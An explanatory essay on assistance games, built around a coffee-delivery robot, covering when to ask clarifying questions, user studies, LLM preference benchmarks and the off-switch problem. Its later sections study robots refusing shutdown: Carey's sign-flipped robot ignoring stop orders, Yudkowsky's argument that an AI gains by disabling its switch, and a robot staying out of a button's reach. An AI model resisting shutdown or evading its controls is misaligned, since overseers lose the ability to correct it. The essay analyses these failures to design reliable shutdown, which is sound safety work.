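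Li and colleagues treat a question as necessary whenever no single action is acceptable under every possible preference. Their rule uses no probabilities and no penalty for asking. Under this rule, the coffee robot would ask even when the cup has a lid, because people who mind would still prefer the long route by 2 points. Asking would lose the robot 0.4 points on average. A designer can borrow the matched pairs and use the value of information to decide whether the robot should ask in each case.

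### People check less after a question

Asking people questions can also change how carefully they check the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each person saw three pieces of advice, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the advice then matched their answers. For example, the assistant might recommend a self-install lock to someone who preferred to install it herself, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive when the task allowed only one.

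| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the advice | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All three differences are statistically significant. At these rates, an assistant that asks questions has to produce at least a quarter fewer flawed answers to keep the number people accept from rising (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75).

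Part of the increase may be harmless. Without questions, the assistant picked people's preferences at random, which gave them more reasons to request changes unrelated to the planted mistake. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph with the mistake, acceptance rose from 57% to 66%, which was not a significant increase. But among people who had answered questions, acceptance of that paragraph was significantly higher when a question had touched on the same part of the decision (72%) than when it hadn't (59%). Those paragraphs also matched the preferences people had just stated, so it isn't clear whether the question itself or the better fit made them less careful.

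People who had answered questions reported less need to double-check, but trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in double-checking.

This study used text on a screen, where a delivery date is easier to overlook than a moving cup of coffee. But if the woman at the desk relaxes after telling the robot what she wants, she may stop it less often when it makes a different mistake. A designer who has measured how often people stop a silent robot shouldn't assume the same rate for one that asks questions. It would be better to plant a few mistakes after the robot's question and count how many of them people catch.

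### When an LLM plays the person

Testing with people is slow, so many studies have an LLM play the person. In REVOIR's breakfast test, this made the answers unrealistically easy to predict. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) ran into other problems.

Several LLMs received planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which a simulated person had told the robot only some of her goals. Each LLM had to list all her goals, given the plan she expected the robot to follow. That plan was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. None of the LLMs asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in conversation, because the prompt asked for the full list in a single response.

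Sikes and Sreedharan then told the LLMs to ask questions first. In the block puzzles, Gemma-4-26B found exactly the right goals in 42% of cases, up from 13%. In puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B did so in 37% of cases, down from 52%. Both models also more often added goals that the person didn't have.

Some of this comes from the simulated person, a version of DeepSeek-R1. It sometimes listed every goal, which left the other LLM nothing to work out and made asking look better than it is. At other times it gave false information, or said there were no goals beyond those already listed, even though the robot hadn't seen its list. Reading a sample of the conversations would reveal these problems.

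Simulated people are more useful for testing what happens when the robot's assumptions are wrong. A designer can make them ignore questions, change their minds or give wrong answers more often than the response model predicts, then see how quickly the score drops.

### Check the cost and the response model

Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point per question, but the woman finds each question as bad as losing 3. The robot asks and ends up with 8.8 − 3 = 5.8 points, 0.2 fewer than if it had kept quiet. If the designer instead subtracts 3 points when the woman finds each question only as bad as losing 1, the robot never asks and loses 1.8 points per delivery. Underestimating how much she minds questions is safer here, though that would change if the robot had many chances to ask.

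If the model's penalty for asking is too low, the robot asks so often that people start to answer without thinking or avoid it. If the penalty is too high, the robot seldom asks and people often have to correct it. A designer can run the robot with several penalty settings and show people the results.

You can detect a wrong response model by watching what people do after they answer. If answers are right 90% of the time, about 5% of the people who say "I don't mind" do mind. If only 60% of answers are right, 22% of them do, and many of those will object when they see the cup coming.

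The designer can also estimate the accuracy of people's answers, without knowing their true preferences, by asking the same people twice. If each answer is right with probability a and the errors are independent, two answers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². That is 82% when a is 0.9 and 52% when a is 0.6. If people misunderstand the question in the same way both times, their answers will look more accurate than they are, so the second question should use different words.

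### When the true preference is missing

The woman may not care about her laptop. Perhaps she dislikes the short route because the robot rolls through the background of her video calls. If the robot asks whether she minds it passing her laptop, she will truthfully say no, but she will still stop it when it takes the short route.

Suppose the robot expects a person to answer correctly 90% of the time, and to make the right choice about stopping it 90% of the time. If she minds, the probability that she says "no" and then stops the robot is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she doesn't mind, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because the two are equal, the robot's belief stays at 0.3, even if the same thing happens every day. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly.

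One remedy is to add a hypothesis for "something else", as KnowNo does with its option for an action not on the list. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.05 and assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations of answer and reaction. Its probability rises to 0.13 after one contradictory delivery and to 0.53 after three in a row. The robot should then ask an open question such as "What would you like me to do differently?"

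### When preferences change

The standard assistance game holds θ fixed, but people change their minds, and some preferences don't exist until something prompts them. *ACCORD* (2026) tests LLM agents on such preferences in 200 simulated shopping and travel tasks. A person may want something impossible and have to settle for less, or may discover a preference only when the agent mentions a feature she hadn't thought of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models tested. The table shows how well it satisfied each kind of preference on the tasks it completed, where 1 is a perfect score.

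| The person's preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Exists from the start, but she doesn't mention it | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Is flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Is impossible, so she has to settle for something else | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Forms only when the agent mentions a feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets partial credit even when it misses them. In shopping, every model did worst on the preferences in the last row. In travel, three of the five models did slightly worse on impossible preferences, although *ACCORD* describes the last row as the hardest for every model in both settings. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of tasks.

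A second version of each agent had to state before every action whether it was unsure about the person's preferences. This didn't help much. In the travel tasks, Claude sent 7.5 messages on average instead of 4.5, and its score barely changed (0.810 to 0.816). Llama 3.1 70B finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks this way, down from 95.7%, because it used up its turns asking questions. Newer models may do better, but asking more questions can't reveal a preference that the person doesn't have yet. To help the person form one, an agent has to present some options. For example, the coffee robot could mention that it can also leave the cup on a side table.

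People's preferences don't change in these tasks, a limitation that matters more for a robot that works in the same office for months. When preferences do change, people typically correct the robot more often as their earlier answers get older. A designer can allow for this by letting θ change in the POMDP's transition probabilities.

Suppose that each day there is a 2% chance that the woman's preference resets, after which she minds with probability 0.3. After a reliable "I don't mind", the robot's belief that she minds rises slowly from zero. By the twelfth day, a perfect answer is worth more than 1 point, so the robot should ask again. After "I mind", it can wait 22 days, because taking the long route needlessly loses only 4 points, while passing the laptop of someone who minds loses 16. If the robot also counted the benefit to later deliveries, it would ask sooner in both cases.

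### Confident and wrong

The most damaging fault is one that stops the robot from asking. Suppose the robot moves to an office where people glance at their laptops 20% of the time, whether or not they mind. Its response model still puts the chance of a glance at 0.6 for people who mind and 0.1 for people who don't. It watches a woman ten times and sees two glances. Each glance multiplies the odds that she minds by 6, and each time she doesn't glance multiplies them by 4/9, so the robot's belief that she minds falls from 0.3 to 0.02. But glances in this office contain no information about who minds, so 30% of the people the robot judges this way do mind.

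At a belief of 0.02, the short route appears to be worth 9.6 points and a perfect answer only 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 points, so the robot takes the short route without asking. That route really averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 points, compared with 7.8 if the robot had asked and 6 if it had always gone round. More watching makes things worse, and after twenty pauses with four glances, the robot's belief is about 0.001.

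Calibration in the old office wouldn't have prevented this, and neither would the value of information, which the robot calculates from the same mistaken belief. Asking some questions regardless of what the robot believes would help. Suppose it asks the first ten people in every new office. If its belief of 0.02 is correct, the unnecessary questions lose 0.68 points each, or 6.8 in total. The chance that two or more people say they mind is then only 1.6%. If the true rate is 0.3, that chance is 85%, and each question gains 3.8 points besides exposing the fault.

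### The off-switch game

A confidently mistaken robot is a bigger problem if it also ignores people who tell it to stop. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot has a possible action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for 0 points, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Its incentive to wait is

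Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

In the coffee example, we can count points relative to the long route, so "off" means taking the long route. The short route is then worth 4 points if she doesn't mind and −16 if she does. If the robot believes there is a 0.3 chance that she minds, acting at once is worth −2 on average, so the best it can do without her is take the long route, for 0. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Δ is 2.8, exactly what a perfect answer was worth earlier. The two match because letting her stop the robot is a way of getting information from her, a parallel that Hadfield-Menell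 and colleagues also point out.

At a belief of 0.02, the incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.32, so even a confident robot has some reason to defer if deferring carries no penalty and the person never makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, Δ becomes 0.32 − 4.24e, and the robot defers only if she is right more than 92.5% of the time. At a belief of 0.3, that threshold falls to 63%.

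A robot can be right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning leads a wrongly confident robot to treat a competent adult like the toddler. They warn that overconfident robots will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. They leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

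### A wrong sign in the reward table

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, took up that question with an example. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of robots, a programming error has changed the minus to a plus. These robots calculate that the risky action is worth at least 2 points whatever θ is, so they take it no matter what the person tells them. In half of these cases, θ is 1 and the action is really worth −50 points. This alone lowers the average score by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, more than the 2 points a robot can earn at best.

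Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. The coffee robot would behave the same way if somebody had typed +10 instead of −10 for people who mind. Its belief of 0.3 could be exactly right, and if the woman shouted that she minds, the robot would believe her and keep going. Asking the first ten people in the office wouldn't expose this fault, because their answers would match the robot's belief. People would discover it only when they tried to stop a robot that expected them to be pleased.

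Carey compares this with a robot that is hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can then tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it doesn't. This scores 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the rule will avoid the place where it applies if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expected to get by continuing, it avoids the button whenever that brings any small benefit.

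He concludes that obedience to a shutdown order should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small, verified module, rather than on a correct prior and reward function. This also seems right to me on practical grounds, because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong.

### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even without a programming error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's side argues that an uncertain AI can do better by refusing to be switched off, learning all it can about people's preferences, and then acting on its conclusion. In the article's caricature, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour,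 and has no further use for people once they have told it the colour.

In the off-switch game, the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that a method for learning values is progress even if it isn't perfect, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing them. He also argued that the AI would let itself be switched off, since it starts with a weak prior and converges only gradually. Yudkowsky accepted that learning values is easier than writing them down, but objected that if the AI learns the wrong values, having learned them from people doesn't make it any easier to switch off.

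We can test both positions on the watching coffee robot. If the true preference is among its hypotheses and its response model has the right figures for glances, its belief approaches the truth as it watches. It loses its reason to defer, but this does no harm because by then it would do what she wants anyway. Under those conditions, the example supports Russell.

In the new office, the figures are wrong. After ten pauses the robot defers only to people who are right more than 92.5% of the time, and after twenty only to those who are right more than 99.5% of the time, although 30% of them still mind. The robot can't tell which office it is in, because its calculations look equally convincing in both. The critics are therefore right that uncertainty about θ can't be a robot's only reason to stop when told. But the fault here is in the response model, and a robot with a fixed reward function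 would have had no reason to defer at all.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a more formal version of this conclusion. It proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the robot knows what the person has observed. If the woman waves the robot back because she has seen a puddle that its cameras missed, the condition about what the robot knows fails.

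For an office robot, a stop button that cuts power to the wheels regardless of what the planner has calculated covers most of these cases. Somebody still has to decide who may press it and when, as the toddler example shows, so *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the requirement relative to particular circumstances. The designer should also check that the robot's routes don't change when the button is moved, in case the robot has found a way to stay out of reach.

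Before anyone gets hurt, designers can test all this by introducing the faults on purpose. They can set the robot's belief to 0.02 or flip a sign in its reward table, then fill the cup with water and have someone tell the robot to stop.
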